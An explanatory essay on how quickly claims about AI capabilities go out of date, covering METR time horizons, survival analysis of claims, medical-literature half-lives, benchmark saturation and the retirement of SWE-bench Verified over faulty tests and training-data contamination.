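# How fast claims about AI capabilities and risks go out of date

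## What does it mean for a claim about AI to go stale?

A capability claim states what an artificial intelligence (AI) system, or AI in general, can or cannot do. Researchers, companies, journalists and governments base such claims on tests of particular systems. Developers release new systems every few weeks or months, while studies and official reports take much longer to write. A claim can therefore go stale, meaning that it was well supported when its author made it but no longer describes current systems when somebody relies on it. How soon this happens depends on the kind of claim and often on its wording.

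*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) published 2,500 exam questions in over a hundred subjects, leaving out questions that the leading systems of the day could answer. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o got 8.0% and 2.7% of them right. The claim "o1, tested in early 2025, scored 8.0% on Humanity's Last Exam" describes a past event and is still true. "AI scores 8% on Humanity's Last Exam" was roughly right at the time, but it is now false, although nothing about the original test has changed. In November 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 working with tools. Phan and colleagues had thought it plausible that models would pass 50% by the end of 2025.

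In *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, an audit of 40 studies, Iacono (2026) treats the problem as partly one of grammar. In Iacono's example, "GPT-4o, queried in September 2024, achieved 68%" is an observation tied to a date, while "Large language models achieve 68%" is a present-tense claim about a group of models that keeps changing. The experiment behind both sentences may be sound.

### Models, benchmarks and elicitation

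A model is a trained AI program, such as GPT-4o. Most of the models in this literature are large language models (LLMs), which learn from very large amounts of text and produce text in reply. A frontier model is one of the most capable models available at a given date, so the label always needs a date. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026), an audit of academic studies that test LLMs, defines the frontier more strictly as the public model with the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single scale of general capability that the research group Epoch AI combines from many benchmarks. Iacono uses "frontier" more loosely, for a recent and highly capable general-purpose system that need not be best at every task.

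A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare models. Humanity's Last Exam is one.

The time horizon is a different sort of measure, developed by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the time a human expert needs for tasks that the model has an even chance of completing. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, runs the model on the same tasks, and fits a curve that relates its success rate to the human time. The time horizon measures how hard a task the model can manage, not how long the model can work alone, though people often read it that way. The even chance applies across tasks of a given length, not to each task. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours it always succeeded at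 roughly a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Time horizons also differ between subject areas. In a note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) put those for visual computer use 40 to 100 times lower than those for software and research tasks.

Elicitation covers the prompts, tools, reasoning settings and effort that testers use to draw out a model's best performance. METR's testers first try a new model on a small practice set, choose the software that will supply its tools and manage its steps, and fix any failures caused by the set-up. They start the thousand or so runs that count only after this. Many testers do much less, and the shortfalls can compound. Gringras and Salahshoor illustrate this with nine factors, including the choice of model, its tools and its reasoning mode. If each factor retains 95% of what the best available choice would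 give, the test as a whole measures 63% of the frontier's performance (0.95 to the ninth power). At 90% each, it measures 39%. They admit that treating the factors as independent is a simplification, since a strong setting in one place can make up for a weak one elsewhere. Even so, a low score may reflect the tester's set-up as much as the model, and readers may blame the model if a claim leaves out the set-up.

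### Claims that were wrong from the start

A claim can go stale only if it had adequate support when its author made it. Some claims that people later drop never had adequate support, and counting them as stale would make AI seem to change faster than it does.

A claim about AI can go stale because a measurement is corrected, even when no new model is involved. METR's curve-fitting procedure included a penalty term that made every fitted curve slightly too shallow, which raised the estimated time horizons of the strongest models. METR (2026) reported in a note on its modelling assumptions that correcting this mistake on 3 March had lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20%. Anyone who quoted the February figures had therefore quoted numbers that were already too high when they were published.

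Faults in the benchmark also make claims unreliable. *HLE-Verified* (2026), a checked and revised version of Humanity's Last Exam, documents flaws in the original and measures how far they bias the reported accuracy. If the answer key is wrong, a model that answers correctly loses the mark. So even the dated sentence about o1 is reliable only as a record of a score, because errors in the key make that score a less accurate measure of what o1 knew. Oh (2026) identifies a separate problem with rankings in *Position*, arguing that calling a system "state of the art" implies that it is meaningfully better than the alternatives, when the evidence is often just a higher average score.

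Over-broad claims are harder to classify. Gringras and Salahshoor describe a composite of the medical studies they saw in 2026. Researchers test GPT-4o mini, a small, cheap model, with a bare prompt and no reasoning mode, tools or web search. The abstract concludes that LLMs fail at clinical diagnosis, and by the weekend a headline says that AI does. This general claim lacked support from the first day, because stronger models were already on sale when the test took place, though a reader a year later might call the headline stale. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that just over half of the abstracts in their audit draw conclusions about AI as a category.

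They don't call such conclusions false, because nobody has rerun the tests on the best models, which might fail too. This restraint seems right. An old test is a reason to check a claim, but it takes a counterexample or a new test to show that the claim has gone stale.

### Model age and claim currency

Iacono distinguishes model age from claim currency, which are easily confused. Model age is the time between a model's release and the publication of a study that tests it. The median in Iacono's 40 studies was 281 days. Claim currency is how far a conclusion still holds after models, tools and products have changed. Assessing it takes judgement about what the conclusion depends on, while model age can be calculated from two dates.

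A claim's age does not determine whether it is stale. Iacono points out that a study of a 500-day-old model may remain the authority on how that model affected its users. A benchmark result 20 days old may already mislead if the testers used a product that switches between several models without telling the user, or if they stated the result as a fact about "AI" in general.

Days are a crude measure of staleness, because one 200-day-old model may have been followed by many more releases than another. The product around a model can also change, through new search tools, memory or default effort, while its name stays the same. For example, Anthropic reported that some requests to Claude Fable 5 which set off its safeguards could go to another model, Opus 4.8, so a study of "Fable 5" might partly be a study of Opus. Iacono calls the first gap generational distance and the second system distance,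 but measured neither.

### How different claims expire

A claim that a model has done something does not go stale, because later releases cannot change what happened. In METR's tests, for example, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded at every attempt on a machine-learning task that its predecessor, Opus 4.5, had failed every time. Someone could still show that such a claim was wrong, for instance because the model had seen the task in training. This task was public, so METR asked Anthropic, which said it had not trained the model on it.

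Ceiling claims, that no current model can do a given thing or do it above a given level, are much more fragile because a single success makes them false. A recent example comes from tests that METR reported in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. That will remain true of the trial, but the broader claim that "AI cannot design a useful evaluation" will be out of date as soon as METR's staff, or anyone else competent to judge, accept a design. Better elicitation of an existing model might be enough to produce one.

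A ranking of AI models goes stale when a stronger model is released. In its modelling note, METR called Opus 4.6 the top performer by time horizon "as of 2026/03/20", at about 12 hours. On 8 May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, which suggests that Opus 4.6 had lost the lead within seven weeks. Narrow leads are less reliable even while they last. In its note on limitations, METR gives error bars of about a factor of two in each direction and says it makes little sense to care whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

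A new record does not refute a claim about a trend. If time horizons double at a steady rate, each stronger model is what the trend predicts. The claim goes stale when the rate changes, and it takes several releases to tell a change of rate from one unusual model. In March 2025, METR estimated that time horizons double about every seven months, but its later estimates are closer to four months. People who still quote the older figure therefore understate how quickly other claims about AI capabilities go out of date.

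Claims about people and institutions usually last longer, because habits, training and procedures change more slowly than software. Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* describes an Oxford University study in which people who asked AI for health advice often got wrong answers, mostly because of how they phrased their questions. People don't get better at describing their symptoms just because a new model is released.

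### Iacono's taxonomy

Iacono sorts claims by subject instead, into four types, and rates how sensitive each is to change.

| Type of claim | Examples | Likely sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Current capability or ranking | Accuracy, pass rates, leaderboard positions, what AI can or cannot do | High after a major new release or a material change in the test set-up |
| Behaviour of a deployed system | Refusals, routing between models, tool use, speed, cost | High when the product, the means of access or the provider's policy changes |
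| Error patterns and mechanisms | Kinds of failure, effects of prompts, whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy | Variable; a pattern may persist when the score changes |
| Human and institutional effects | Trust, learning, adoption, workflow, assessment | Often slower, but still dependent on the model people used |

Each type also comes with a minimum reporting or updating step. The second type covers changes that sorting claims by the event that makes them outdated tends to miss, because a provider can change what its product refuses to do, or what it costs, without releasing a new model. The third type is useful because it separates how often a model fails from why it fails, and a new model may make half as many mistakes but still make them for the same reason.

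The first type is too coarse for some purposes. It groups claims that AI can do something with claims that it cannot, even though a demonstrated success stays true and a limit may not last. The scheme also has no separate type for claims about trends.

Iacono presents the taxonomy as a proposed reporting aid, not a validated expiry schedule. It gives no number of days after which a claim of any type lapses, and the "half-lives" in the paper's title are a metaphor. It is based on 40 studies that one person chose for variety and coded alone. Iacono leaves it to later work to test whether two reviewers would put the same claim in the same row.

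### Several claims in one paper

A single verdict on whether a whole paper is out of date rarely works, as the Oxford study shows. Its participants used GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 and Cohere's Command R+, and by the time of the Axios article OpenAI had moved ChatGPT on to GPT-5.2. How often those three models gave wrong advice is a poor guide to how often a newer model would. The finding about users' questions is more likely to last, though it also depends on the model, since a system that asked more follow-up questions might make up for a user's badly put question. The record of what participants did in the trial will not change. For this reason Iacono argues that researchers should refresh individual claims rather than whole papers.

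Humanity's Last Exam contains the same mixture. The scores it reports for o1 and GPT-4o are facts tied to a date. The abstract's statement that the best models "demonstrate low accuracy" was true in January 2025 and has since gone stale. The forecast about passing 50% included a deadline. Phan and colleagues also argued that a high score alone would not show that a model can do research independently, because the exam asks closed questions with known answers. That argument depends on the exam's design, so new models can't make it out of date.

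## How is the half-life of a body of claims measured?

To measure how fast claims go stale, a researcher has to follow a defined set of them and record when each one stops describing current systems. The tools for this come from survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live after a diagnosis. The survival function S(t) is the share of claims still current at time t after they were made. It starts at 1 and falls as claims go stale. The half-life is the time at which S(t) = 0.5.

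The hazard rate is the rate at which claims go stale at a given age, counting only those that have lasted that long. If 200 claims are still current after six months and 20 of them go stale in the next month, the hazard at that age is about 10% a month. If the hazard is a constant λ at every age, the share of claims still current at age t is S(t) = e^(−λt), and the half-life is ln 2/λ. At 0.1 a month, half of the claims go stale within about seven months, and half of the rest within another seven.

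This regularity requires a constant hazard. Ord (2025) points out in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that when the hazard is constant, the half-life is also the median remaining lifespan from any starting time, which is true of no other survival curve. Radioactive atoms have a constant hazard because their chance of decaying in the next minute does not depend on their age. If the hazard is not constant, we can still find the time by which half of the claims have gone out of date, but that figure does not predict how long the other half will last.

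A mixed set of claims will not have a constant hazard even if every claim in it does. Suppose that half the claims are rankings with a half-life of three months, and half are findings about users with a half-life of three years. Half of the set is out of date after a little over eight months. The rest takes almost 28 more months to halve because most of the remaining claims are findings about users, so the set seems to become more durable with age even though no single claim does.

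The same effect complicates a debate about AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks using tools. Ord suggested in 2025 that an agent has a roughly constant chance of failing for each minute a task would take a human, and warned in a footnote that a mix of easier and harder tasks would make this rate appear to fall. In 2026 Ord concluded that the rate really falls as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, then proved that the usual curve of success against task length cannot show this, because a mix of constant failure rates can produce the same curve. Repeated runs of the same task help to separate the two explanations. A claim goes out of date only once, so a study of claims would instead have to sort them by type before fitting a curve.

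New models also make the hazard uneven, because one release can overtake many claims on the same day. Iacono lists the gains OpenAI reported for GPT-5.6 over GPT-5.5 on four benchmarks, from 5.8 points on Agents' Last Exam to 15.1 on OSWorld 2.0. Claims that GPT-5.5 had the best available score on each of these benchmarks would all have expired together. The hazard therefore depends on the date as well as on a claim's age. A survival curve can hide this if the claims were made in many different months, because one release then makes them expire at many different ages.

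### Half-lives of literature and of medical conclusions

Information scientists borrowed "half-life" from nuclear physics to describe how fast scientific literature falls out of use. Burton and Kebler (1960), in *The "half-life" of some scientific and technical literatures*, examined the analogy and thought it might help libraries plan their collections. Later writers credited them with the idea, but Száva-Kováts (2002), in *Unfounded attribution of the "half-life" index-number of literature obsolescence*, showed that others had used the term earlier and that Burton and Kebler had granted the analogy only "some validity". A year after their article, Burton proposed the term "median age" instead.

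"Median age" is a better name than "half-life" for this figure. As *The "Half-Life" of Periodical Literature* explains, people commonly take it to mean the time during which half of the currently active literature was published. It is measured backward from what people read today, whereas S(t) is measured forward from the date of a claim. A fast-growing field will have a low median age because most of its papers are new, even if none of the old ones has lost its value.

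Poynard, Munteanu and colleagues (2002), in *Truth Survival in Clinical Research*, asked how long conclusions stay true. They took 474 articles on cirrhosis and hepatitis from 1945 to 1999 and picked the conclusion from each abstract that best summed up the findings. Six liver specialists, who did not know the date, journal, authors or method, classed each conclusion as still true, obsolete or false. They judged 60% still true in 2000, 19% obsolete and 21% false, and the half-life was 45 years.

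Conclusions from studies with better methods lasted no longer than the rest. Among randomised trials, 68% of negative conclusions survived for 50 years, compared with 14% of positive ones. I expect negative claims about AI to go out of date faster than positive ones, because developers keep replacing models that fail, whereas a drug that does not work stays the same.

In *Hirsch Index and Truth Survival in Clinical Research* (Poynard, Thabut and colleagues, 2010), the team returned to the same articles and again reported a half-life of 45 years. An estimated 85% of conclusions survived for 20 years and 52% for 40. That is a loss of about 0.8% a year over the first two decades and 2.5% a year over the next two, so the hazard was far from constant.

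The update also corrected a dating mistake in the original analysis, which had treated every failed conclusion as if it had lasted until the specialists judged it in 2000. A 1950 finding refuted in 1960 would have counted as surviving for 50 years. For the update, the team estimated the year each conclusion failed.

The way the team collected verdicts may also affect the measured half-life. When the specialists reviewed their judgements in 2009, they downgraded only three of the 285 conclusions that had stood in 2000. If conclusions failed at a constant rate with a 45-year half-life, about 37 would have been downgraded. The surviving conclusions may have been unusually sound, but people asked to review their own earlier verdicts may also be slow to change them.

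### When systematic reviews need updating

A systematic review gathers all the studies on a question and often combines their results. *How quickly do systematic reviews go out of date?* (2007) is probably the best model for a study of AI claims. It followed 100 reviews of drugs, devices and procedures, published between 1995 and 2005, until new evidence produced a signal that the review needed updating. Shojania, Sampson and colleagues (2007) defined what counted as a signal in *Definitions and Criteria for Signals for Updating Systematic Reviews*.

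The quantitative signals concerned deaths or an outcome the original review had named as primary. The team recalculated the review's result with the new trials included, and counted a signal if the result gained or lost statistical significance or if the size of the effect changed by at least half. For example, a treatment that had seemed to cut the risk of death by 30% might now cut it by only 10%. A result that merely moved from just inside the usual significance threshold to just outside it did not count.

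For the qualitative signals, the team compared each review's wording with that of new meta-analyses, major trials, clinical guidelines and textbooks. They placed each conclusion on a five-point scale from "definitely effective" to "definitely ineffective". A move of two points counted as a potentially invalidating change, and a move of one point or an important new caveat counted as a major change. Evidence of serious harm, or of a clearly superior treatment, could also invalidate a review's advice even if its original finding was still correct.

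A signal occurred for 57 of the 100 reviews, and the median survival without one was 5.5 years (95% confidence interval 4.6 to 7.6). A signal had occurred by publication for 7% of reviews, within one year for 15%, and within two years for 23%. Reviews on cardiovascular topics had 2.7 times the hazard of a signal that other reviews had.

The results depended heavily on the date from which time was counted. Only 4% of reviews had a signal within a year of the end of their literature search, and 11% within two years. The figures are higher when counted from publication because the evidence had already been ageing since the search ended.

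These figures also depend heavily on what counts as a signal. Shojania and colleagues looked for updated results that differed from the original ones by a statistically significant amount, and found none. *Time-to-update of systematic reviews relative to the availability of new evidence* examined 682 reviews that Cochrane published in 2010. By June 2017, 204 of them had been updated and included a meta-analysis of a primary outcome. The conclusion had changed in only eight of the 204, and more than half had no new trials to add to that analysis. The 5.5 years are therefore better read as the time until a review needs another look than until it is wrong.

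Signals are still useful for deciding which reviews to check. *Assessment of a Method To Detect Signals for Updating Systematic Reviews* (Shekelle, Motala and Johnsen) compared the priorities a surveillance system assigned to reviews with the changes later updates made to their conclusions. Agreement was 0.74, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

### An invented example with ten AI claims

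Suppose a researcher follows ten claims about AI until December 2026. Six have gone stale by then and four still stand. The table lists the claims by how many months each stayed current or, if it still stands, how many months the researcher has followed it.

| Claim | Made | Overtaken | Months | Claims still followed at that age | Estimated share still current |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | January 2025 | April 2025 | 3 | 10 | 90% |
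| B | August 2026 | Still stands | 4 | 9 | 90% |
| C | March 2025 | August 2025 | 5 | 8 | 67.5% (after C and D) |
| D | September 2025 | February 2026 | 5 | 8 | 67.5% (after C and D) |
| E | May 2026 | Still stands | 7 | 6 | 67.5% |
| F | June 2025 | February 2026 | 8 | 5 | 54% |
| G | January 2025 | February 2026 | 13 | 4 | 40.5% |
| H | October 2025 | Still stands | 14 | 3 | 40.5% |
| I | April 2025 | August 2026 | 16 | 2 | 20.3% |
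| J | February 2025 | Still stands | 22 | 1 | 20.3% |

The four standing claims are censored, meaning their full lifespans are unknown. Claim B has lasted four months so far and might last five or fifty. With the Kaplan–Meier method, which Poynard and colleagues also used, the researcher counts each claim for as long as it has been followed and then drops it from the calculation. Whenever a claim goes stale, the researcher multiplies the estimated share of claims still standing by the fraction of the remaining claims that survived. One of ten went stale at three months, which leaves 90%. Two of eight went stale at five months, which leaves 90% × 6/8 = 67.5%. The estimate first drops below half at 13 months, so the median survival is 13 months.

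Cruder methods give much shorter half-lives. The median for the six stale claims alone is only 6.5 months, because leaving out the others discards most of the evidence that claims last. Treating the four standing claims as if they had all expired in December 2026 gives 7.5 months.

The method assumes that censored cases have the same prospects as those still under observation. The tutorial *Survival Analysis Part I* calls this uninformative censoring. AI claims may well violate this assumption. If progress is speeding up, claims B and E, both made in 2026, will probably not last as long as similar claims from early 2025, and the median of 13 months will be too long for claims made now.

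Ten claims are also too few for a reliable estimate, especially if one release overtook several of them. If a single release in February 2026 overtook D, F and G, for example, a four-month delay to that release would have raised the median from 13 months to 16. A larger study would have the same problem if a handful of releases overtook hundreds of claims, so its margin of error should reflect the number of releases as well as the number of claims.

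### What a study of AI claims would need

No published study seems to have followed a defined sample of AI claims until they went out of date. The "half-lives" in the title of Iacono's audit are a metaphor, and only three of the 40 studies it covered had clearly rerun any of their tests on a successor model.

Some studies measure how long models last, which is related to how long claims about them last. Trišović (2026), in *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science*, tracked researchers' use of 62 models and defined lifespan as the time a model's use stays above half its peak. Lifespan was 23% shorter for each later release year. The calculation left out models whose use was still rising, which could make recent models look shorter-lived than they are, though Trišović found the same trend after changing the minimum age for inclusion. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical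 AI Publications* (2026) covers 5,242 papers and counts the days from publication until the developer retires the model. Retirement can stop others from repeating a test, but it does not make the result wrong, and researchers may stop using a model whose published results still apply to its successors.

A proper study would start with a sampling frame, a list of claims from which to draw the sample before anyone knows which of them failed. A collection of famous wrong predictions would make the half-life look far too short. *LLLMs* (2025), a survey of research on the limitations of large language models, sorts papers by topics such as reasoning and hallucination. It could supply many claims about what AI cannot do, but not a balanced sample of claims about what AI can do or claims by companies and governments. The researchers would also have to leave out records of past test results, which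 cannot go out of date, and claims that lacked support from the start.

The study would then need a rule for when a claim counts as "overtaken". For a ceiling claim, this could be one documented result above the stated limit. For a claim about typical performance, it could be a change of at least half in the error rate, modeled on Shojania and colleagues' rule for effect sizes. The choice of rule can determine whether a finding counts as overtaken. *LatentMD* (2026) reports that language models often fail to correctly mark where a block of formatted text ends. Retests on seven newer models found the problem unchanged in six. The claim that most models have this problem survived, but the finding would count as overtaken under a rule that requires only one better model.

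Some claims will survive only because nobody has retested them. Medicine has a steady supply of new trials on old questions, but the low number of reruns in Iacono's audit suggests that AI researchers seldom revisit old claims. The study would probably have to include its own retests of many claims, with a fixed policy on how much effort to put into elicitation.

Finally, the researchers would need four dates for each claim: when the original test took place, when the claim was published, when the model that made it outdated came out, and when someone showed that it was outdated. A model released in February may make a claim outdated, but nobody may check until August. If the researchers know only that a claim held in one test and failed in the next, they should record the interval between the two tests rather than pick a date within it.

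### Doubling time and half-life

METR's doubling time for the time horizon, recently about four months, describes how fast one measured quantity grows. It is not the half-life of a set of claims, which also depends on how much room each claim left for improvement.

Suppose that the best model has a time horizon of 16 hours, which doubles smoothly every four months. The claim that no model exceeds 20 hours will fail in less than six weeks, while the claim that no model exceeds 128 hours will last for a year. The half-life of such claims would match the doubling time only if the median claim set its limit at twice the current best. If every claim set the same limit on the same day, they would all fail together, unlike atoms in radioactive decay. A finding about how patients describe their symptoms sets no such limit for models to exceed.

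Ord uses "half-life" in another sense. If an agent's chance of failure per minute of human working time is constant, its 50% time horizon is its half-life. This was 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It does not measure how long a claim about the model stays current.

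## How long do benchmarks stay informative?

Many claims about AI capabilities rest on benchmark scores. A new benchmark usually separates models well. For example, one might get 20% of the questions right and another 35%. As models improve, the gaps close, and the benchmark is saturated once its scores no longer show which of the best models is better. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* cites a warning from Stanford University's 2026 AI Index that models now take only months to outgrow tests whose makers expected them to stay hard for years. Still, some benchmarks have lasted for years, and how long a benchmark stays informative also depends on how one measures saturation.

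### How scores stop separating models

Models' scores can differ less as they approach 100%. Two models that both score above 95% are less than five points apart.

Small gaps between models' scores are hard to tell from measurement error. A benchmark's questions are a sample of those its makers could have asked, and a different sample would have produced slightly different scores. The typical size of this chance variation is the standard error, which is √(s(1 − s)/n) for a model that gets a share s of n questions right. At 95% on 500 questions, that is about 1 point. The standard error of the difference between two such models is about 1.4 points, so a gap of less than about 2.7 points could easily be luck. Comparing the models question by question can detect somewhat smaller gaps, because both answered the same questions.

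Mistakes in the answer key lower the highest score a model can reach by being right. If 5% of the answers are wrong, a model that knows everything scores about 95%, and it can do better only by repeating the key's mistakes. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reviewed the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. For about 29% of them, published research directly contradicted the official answer, as Baack, Buschek and Bohacek note in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (2026). Biology, medicine and chemistry make up about 18% of the exam. If the same error rate held for all of those questions, their errors alone would lower the highest score a model could reach by being right to about 95%.

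### A study of 60 benchmarks

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, tried to measure how common saturation is and what drives it. They found 190 benchmarks in 61 reports that major developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. They kept text-only benchmarks that had clear scoring rules and usable leaderboards and appeared in at least five of the reports. They then added others to fill gaps, for example in languages other than English, which brought the total to 60. A team of 23 researchers helped record 14 properties of each benchmark's task design, data and scoring, including its size and languages, who wrote the questions, whether the test data were public, and whether models chose from a list of answers or wrote their own.

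They call a benchmark saturated when its scores can't reliably distinguish the top models and the best score is close to the highest attainable. If the top models' scores bunch together well below that level, they call it stagnation, which may end when a new kind of model arrives.

Their saturation index compares the gap between the best and the fifth-best score with the measurement error. If s₁ and s₅ are those two scores and n is the number of questions, then:

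- SE = √((s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n)
- R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE
- S = e^(−R²)

The index S is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the error, and close to 0 when the gap is large. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation high when S is at least 0.7 and very high when it is at least 0.9. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, OpenAI's o3 led with 99.2% and the fifth-placed model had 98.2%. The gap is 1 point and the error is 3.4 points, so R is 0.30 and S is 0.92. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gap at the time was 11.4 points and S was 0.22.

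By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation, including 14 in the very high group. Akhtar and colleagues list five hypotheses about the causes and also test a sixth, about questions built from templates.

| Hypothesis | Result |
|---|---|
| Public benchmarks saturate faster than private ones | No meaningful difference (56 public, 4 private) |
| English-only benchmarks saturate faster than multilingual ones | True of the raw figures, but the multilingual benchmarks were younger (32.9 months on average, against 48.9) |
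| Human-written benchmarks resist saturation better than synthetic ones | Mixed: expert-written benchmarks held up better than crowdsourced ones of similar age, while synthetic ones had low saturation but were new |
| Multiple-choice and similar formats saturate faster than open-ended ones | No meaningful difference (28 closed, 31 open) |
| Older and more widely used benchmarks saturate faster | Age mattered; citations and use in developers' reports did not, once age was taken into account |
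| Benchmarks without templates resist saturation better | No significant difference (46 without, 14 with) |

The effect of age is modest. Among benchmarks up to two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. That difference is not statistically significant on its own, but age was one of the two most consistent predictors in a regression that included the other properties. The other predictor was size, and benchmarks with more questions tended to be less saturated. Part of the size effect comes from how the index is calculated, because a larger n reduces the error and so raises R.

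Benchmark makers often keep questions secret so that models cannot learn the answers in training. Akhtar and colleagues conclude that secrecy alone does not prevent saturation. The four private benchmarks they studied are enough to support that conclusion, but too few to rule out that secrecy delays saturation.

The finding that nearly half of the benchmarks were saturated also depends on the formula's use of √n, where ordinary sampling error would have n. Akhtar and colleagues chose √n so that the number of questions would not dominate the result, but this makes the assumed error much larger. With n, the index for MATH-500 falls from 0.92 to 0.14, and the index for LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, falls from 0.77 to almost zero. The formula also leaves out the second half of the definition, because it takes the best score so far as the ceiling. LiveBench, whose makers regularly update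 its questions, has an index of 0.99 although its top models score only about 79%. That looks like stagnation, so the count of 29 probably includes stagnant benchmarks as well as saturated ones.

We can't tell from these results how long a benchmark takes to saturate, because Akhtar and colleagues looked at each one only once. They know how old it was and whether it had saturated by then, but not when it did. If unsaturated benchmarks were equally likely to saturate in each year, and 43% did so within two years, about 75% would saturate within five years, well above the 54.5% in the study. Perhaps newer benchmarks saturate faster than older ones did, or perhaps those that remain unsaturated after two years are unusually durable, and data from a single point in time can't settle which. The sample also leaves out benchmarks that developers dropped before using them in five reports, some of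 which may have saturated very quickly.

Benchmark saturation predates today's chatbots. According to Akhtar and colleagues, Ott and colleagues showed in 2022 that saturation was common and observed that scores on a popular benchmark often rise quickly after its release and then level off. Ott and colleagues did not quantify saturation or analyse its causes, so their work does not provide the missing benchmark lifetimes either.

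### Five benchmark histories

The histories of individual benchmarks give some idea of how quickly they stop being informative. Akhtar and colleagues give the first scores for MATH-500 and for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. CodingFleet's *Claude Fable 5 complete review* has a much more recent GPQA score. R&D World (2026) compiled the June 2026 scores for the two programming benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, from developers' documents. The latest score on Humanity's Last Exam is from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

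| Benchmark | Launch | Early top score | Later top score | Time from launch to later score | What differs between the scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | March 2021 | 6.9% (GPT-2) | 99.2% (o3, 2025) | About 4 years | GPT-2 took the larger MATH test from which the 500 problems come |
| GPQA Diamond | November 2023 | 38.8% (GPT-4) | 94.5% (Claude Fable 5, June 2026) | 31 months | Prompts and reasoning settings |
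| SWE-bench Verified | August 2024 | 74.9% (a year after launch) | 95.5% (Claude Mythos 5, June 2026) | 22 months | Tools, and the number of tasks used |
| Humanity's Last Exam | January 2025 | 8.0% (o1, no tools) | 74.2% (Claude Fable 5.2, with tools, November 2026) | 22 months | Tools |
| SWE-bench Pro | Autumn 2025 | 23.3% | 80.3% (Claude Mythos 5, June 2026) | About 8 months | Tools |

Among recent benchmarks, GPQA Diamond stayed informative the longest. In May 2026, 30 months after GPQA Diamond's launch, Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) described it as having "remarkable staying power" but being "clearly saturated". CodingFleet's figures are consistent with this, as four leading models score between 91.3% and 94.5%. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified after 18 months, and SWE-bench Pro was useful for even less time. However, five famous benchmarks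 are not enough to estimate how long benchmarks last on average.

o1 scored 8.0% on Humanity's Last Exam without tools, so its score is not directly comparable with the later 74.2%. Vellum, an AI software company, lists 60.9% for Claude Fable 5.1 without tools, so most of the gain would remain if tools were excluded.

That benchmark also looked close to saturated shortly before its top score jumped. With tools, Claude Mythos Preview scored 64.7% and Mythos 5 scored 64.5%, according to R&D World. Vellum lists 65.0% for Fable 5.1, 63.8% for Fable 5 and 63.6% for Opus 5. Because the answer key has known errors, 65% could have been mistaken for the highest achievable score, and Akhtar and colleagues' formula gives these five scores an index of 0.98. Then Fable 5.2 scored 74.2%, and the index for the new top five is 0.28. These are all Anthropic models, and Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are versions of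 the same model, so a full leaderboard would give different index values. Still, a plateau across several releases was not enough to show that scores could rise no further.

### When the score is beaten and when the test fails

When new models beat an old score, as on Humanity's Last Exam, anyone who quoted the old score can update the claim with the latest one. A claim can also lose its support because the test no longer measures what people use it to measure, and a newer score on the same test does not fix that.

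OpenAI says this happened to SWE-bench Verified, which it had released. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* explains that each task comes from a real problem that programmers had fixed in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model must write its own fix that passes the tests that came with the original one. In the six months leading up to early 2026, the top score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the benchmark was responsible for the slow progress.

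OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives faulty tests as one of two reasons for abandoning the benchmark. At least six experienced engineers examined each of 138 problems that o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts, and serious faults were found in 59.4% of the problems. Many tests required a detail that the task description never mentioned, such as a function called get_annotation when a correct solution could have used any name. Other tests checked for features that the description left out.

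OpenAI's other reason was contamination, meaning that models had been trained on test material. OpenAI had GPT-5 prompt GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem. OpenAI concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had been trained on.

The audit makes later scores hard to interpret. About 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems (16%) are faulty, so a model that solved all the others and none of these would score about 84%. Four months later, Mythos 5 scored 95.5%. If Anthropic used the same 500 tasks and tests, the model must have passed at least 60 or so of the faulty ones. It may have worked out the hidden requirements from the surrounding code or remembered them from training, but the score alone isn't enough to tell which.

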